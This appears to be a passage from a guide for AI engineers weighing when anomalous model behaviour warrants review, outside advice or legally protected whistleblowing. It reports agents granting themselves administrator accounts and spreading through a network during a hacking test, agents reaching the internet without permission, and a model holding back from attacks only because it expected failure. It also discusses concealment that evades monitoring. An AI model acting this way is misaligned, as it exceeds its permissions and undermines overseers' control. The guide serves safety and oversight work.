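The harm from missing a real safety risk is usually the hardest quantity to estimate. An engineer can start by asking what would happen if everyone ignored the anomaly until the problem showed up somewhere else.

The right response depends largely on what the agent could reach and change, which may be more than its official permissions suggest. When OpenAI's on-call staff let the hacking test continue in June, agents had already given themselves administrator accounts, and nobody had noticed.

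Irreversible damage deserves a higher estimate of harm. An engineer can restore a deleted file from a backup in minutes, but can't recall a malicious program after strangers have installed it. Behavior that a model learned in training is also hard to undo.

Small harms add up if they recur. If an anomaly occurs twice a week and each occurrence does half as much harm as a false alarm, ignoring it for a year does about 50 times as much harm as a false alarm. The engineer therefore needs to estimate both how often the problem happens and how long it would go unnoticed.

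Signs of concealment make a problem likely to last longer, may raise the probability of danger, and make a review less useful. If concealment cuts the panel's hit rate from 90% to 60%, the upper threshold drops from 15% to about 4%, so the engineer at 7.5% should act without waiting for the panel's verdict. California's frontier AI law, SB 53, also treats concealment as serious before anyone is harmed. Its definitions, reproduced in Public.Law's *Labor Code section 1107*, count a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring as a "critical safety incident" if the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

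Finally, the engineer should ask whether a more capable model would do something worse. GPT-5.5, for example, refrained from attacking outsiders mainly because it predicted that it would fail. Even a failed attempt that does no harm can justify a high C_M if the company plans to train the next model the same way.

These factors produce a range of outcomes. Suppose that after a miss there is a 90% chance someone catches the problem later, with a loss of 10, a 9% chance of harm with a loss of 100, and a 1% chance of harm with a loss of 3,200. The expected loss is 9 + 9 + 32 = 50. Almost two-thirds of it comes from the least likely outcome, which is also the one the engineer knows least about.

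### Do invented costs give false precision?

Engineers can only guess how much worse a miss is than a false alarm, so a threshold of 14.9% would look far more exact than it is. But they may not need an exact figure. If the probability of a genuine risk is 7.5%, a review is the best choice whenever a miss is between about 1.1 and 109 times as bad as a false alarm, assuming the same panel and review burden as above and no harm during the review. Two colleagues who put the ratio at 10 and 100 can therefore agree to send the anomaly to the panel.

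Engineers who don't use numbers are still weighing a miss against a false alarm. Someone who dismisses the same anomaly without a review is acting as if a miss were hardly worse than a false alarm. Writing down how bad each error would be lets a colleague challenge that assumption.

The objection is stronger when the worst outcome is a catastrophe. If a miss is a million times as bad as a false alarm, then under the rule the engineer should act on any chance of danger above roughly one in 113,000. No one can tell a probability that small from one ten times smaller, and a company that followed the rule literally would have to stop work over almost every anomaly. Fixed limits set in advance make more sense in such cases, such as never letting a test agent keep an unexplained connection to the internet.

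People can also adjust their estimates of how bad each mistake would be to get the answer they want. A manager with a launch next week may think that a delay would be terrible and that missing a real risk would be manageable. The company can make this harder by agreeing on rough estimates for common kinds of anomaly before one occurs, just as it would set the criteria for a review in advance. The person facing the deadline shouldn't set these estimates alone.

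What an engineer stands to lose by raising an alarm can differ from what the company or the public stands to lose. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) describes how the OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo put nearly $2 million in vested equity at risk in 2024 by refusing to sign a lifelong agreement not to criticise the company. OpenAI backed down after press coverage. An engineer who fears a loss like that may stay quiet even when the danger is likely enough to justify raising an alarm for everyone else's sake.

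### Asking an outsider without giving away secrets

An internal review is usually the quickest way to resolve a doubt, because a colleague can look at the raw evidence. If every suitable colleague worked on the system, or the doubt concerns the company's own decisions, an engineer may want an outside opinion but have no right to share the transcript.

The AI Whistleblower Initiative designed its Third Opinion service for this situation. AIWI describes the process as follows:

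1. The engineer writes a question that contains no confidential information and does not identify them or their employer.
2. They submit it through Tor, a network that hides where a message comes from, preferably from a private computer. They get a code for logging back in, and have to check for replies because AIWI keeps no contact details.
3. AIWI arranges an anonymous call to refine the question and discuss which experts to ask. The engineer says what type of organisation they work for, so that AIWI can avoid experts with ties to it.
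4. AIWI approaches the experts, who see the question only after agreeing to keep it confidential. The engineer can suggest names and can refuse to have unknown experts see the question.
5. AIWI passes on the answers and any follow-up questions.
6. The engineer decides what to do next. AIWI can put them in touch with a support organisation where legal privilege would cover confidential details. It deletes the conversation after 21 days without activity.

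AIWI acknowledges that the engineer's anonymity isn't guaranteed. A court might also be able to force AIWI to hand over messages it has not yet deleted.

In AIWI's worked example, an employee called Tom learns that his company does not publish its model evaluations and wonders whether he is overreacting. He first asks, "Should my lab publish their model evals?" That question invites a yes-or-no answer from people who know nothing about his company. With AIWI's help, he instead asks which factors should decide whether a lab publishes, when it should or shouldn't, and what leading labs have done in public. He can then compare the answers with what he knows.

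AIWI calls this a threshold question, because it asks where a concern becomes serious. The engineer with the unexplained connection could ask:

*"An agent that should have no internet access reaches an outside site during a programming test. What evidence would distinguish a faulty setting from a habit of looking up answers? Which findings would justify stopping the work immediately?"*

The question leaves out the company, the model, the test and the date. AIWI suggests asking whether a knowledgeable colleague who read it could tell where it came from. They probably couldn't, since several companies have reported agents reaching the internet during tests. A question about an unusual training method might reveal its author even without any names in it.

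An expert who reads such a description may suggest an innocent cause the engineer has overlooked or a test that would separate two explanations. Someone who has worked with many models may also know how often a particular warning sign appears in harmless runs, which a single team can seldom work out from its own cases.

But the expert can't check whether the log is accurate, rerun the task or see what else the agent could reach. They also depend on the engineer's choice of details. If the engineer writes that the agent "deleted the evidence", an expert may reasonably suspect deception, but would think differently if they knew that a clean-up script deletes the same file after every run. It is safer to describe what happened without interpreting it, and to ask what would make it more or less worrying. The engineer can then apply the answer to facts that the expert hasn't seen.

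Third Opinion is also slow. Tom's answers take about three weeks, and AIWI warns that gathering answers can take several weeks. If a pause does 0.1 units of harm a day, three weeks of waiting would do 2.1, more than twice the harm of a false alarm. The service is therefore better suited to lasting doubts, such as whether a company's monitoring is adequate, than to an agent that may be attacking something now.

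AIWI does not guarantee that Third Opinion will find an expert or that the expert's answer will be correct. It also does not appear to have published how many people have used the service, how long they waited or whether the advice was right, so there is no way yet to tell whether the service reduces false alarms, missed risks or both.

The White House's SI Force has given developers of the most advanced models until 31 December 2026 to hire external safety auditors, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). It isn't clear whether those auditors will take questions from individual employees.

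If a stripped description isn't enough, an engineer in the United States can take the details to a lawyer. LawAI's *How to design AI whistleblower legislation* explains that federal law gives immunity to people who disclose trade secrets in confidence to a lawyer or government official, but only to report or investigate a suspected violation of the law. A dangerous anomaly may not break any law, so the engineer should ask the lawyer which details they may share before sharing them.

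### How sure the law requires someone to be

Laws that protect people who report dangers generally require a belief that was reasonable given what the person knew, rather than proof, so a report can turn out to be wrong and still qualify for protection. The laws differ more in which dangers and people they cover.

| Law | Status | Belief required | Whom it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53: protection from retaliation | In force since January 2026 | "Reasonable cause to believe" that there is a danger from a catastrophic risk, or that the developer broke SB 53's transparency rules | Employees who handle the risk of critical safety incidents |
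| California's SB 53: anonymous internal channel | In force since January 2026 | Good faith | The same employees, at large developers |
| EU Whistleblower Directive | Covers breaches of the AI Act since August 2026 | "Reasonable grounds to believe" that the information is true and within the directive's scope | Employees, contractors, suppliers and others |
| US AI Whistleblower Protection Act | Bill | "Reasonably believes" that there is a security weakness, a breach of federal law, or a failure to respond properly to a serious danger | Current and former employees and contractors |

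Under California law, as published by FindLaw, employees can report to the state's attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or a colleague with the authority to investigate. An employee who alleges retaliation has to show that the report probably contributed to the company's decision. The company then needs clear and convincing evidence that it would have made the same decision anyway.

The law requires only a modest degree of belief, but the danger must be very large. A "catastrophic risk" is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The harm must also come from expert-level help with weapons of mass destruction, a cyberattack or serious crime carried out without meaningful human oversight, or a model evading control. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections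 in SB 53* warns that potential whistleblowers will struggle to calculate whether a new kind of risk is large enough. An engineer who had noticed OpenAI's agents moving through the network in June would have had good grounds for concern, but might not have had reasonable cause to expect harm on that scale.

LawAI also warns that SB 53 lets employees use the anonymous internal channel in good faith without reasonable cause, but may give them no claim if the company then identifies and punishes them. The law leaves out contractors and doesn't make clear which employees count as responsible for critical safety risks. Any employee can still report a suspected violation of the law, including a company's failure to report a critical safety incident to the state within 15 days.

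The European Union's rules set a similar standard of belief but apply to breaches of the law. *Directive (EU) 2019/1937 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2019) protects people who had reasonable grounds to believe their information was true when they reported it. This information can include "reasonable suspicions", but a breach that hasn't happened yet must be very likely, so a 7.5% chance would probably fall short. An engineer who reasonably suspects that a breach has already occurred doesn't need to wait for proof, and can report it to the authorities without first reporting it internally.

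Since November 2025 the EU's AI Office has run a reporting channel for people who work with AI companies. Its staff will assess a concern even if the person has no definite proof, according to AIWI's *EU AI Office Whistleblowing Channel Announced* (2025). AIWI discloses there that it advised on the channel's policies. People outside the EU can use the channel, but using it doesn't give an engineer with a Californian contract European protection from retaliation. Even within the EU, some member states may be late in extending the EU's whistleblower directive to the AI Act, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu.

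A report to the AI Office is unlikely to stop anything quickly. eucrim's *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool* lists deadlines of seven working days to confirm receipt, 14 to say whether the office can handle the case, and three to six months to report on follow-up. The office has had formal powers to investigate companies and enforce the rules on general-purpose models since 2 August 2026, but it prefers to start with what it calls technical compliance dialogues, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026).

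The US Congress' proposed *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025) would cover many more dangers than SB 53. It would protect reports of a company's failure to respond appropriately to a "substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security. It sets no minimum number of deaths and does not require the company to have broken a law. Senators introduced it in May 2025, and in June 2026 two of them proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill. Sayidali and colleagues still described both as proposals that August, and neither appears to have become law by early December.

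The bill also has gaps. Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, argue that employees would have to show both that a danger existed and that the company responded badly to it, so an employer could defend itself by pointing to almost any response. The bill would also not cover staff of independent testing organisations who examine a company's models but are not its employees or contractors. Bullock and Arnold (2025), in *Protecting AI Whistleblowers*, expect it not to protect reports about highly speculative harms or disclosures to the media.

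None of these texts defines "reasonable" as a percentage. An engineer whose estimate is 7.5% would be wrong to report that the model is dangerous, but can report what the logs show, which explanations remain possible, how likely each seems and what harm could follow. SB 53 may suit such a report better than the European directive because it concerns material risks and doesn't require the harm itself to be likely. Dated notes, written before the outcome was known and kept on the company's own systems, would help show that the engineer's belief was reasonable at the time.
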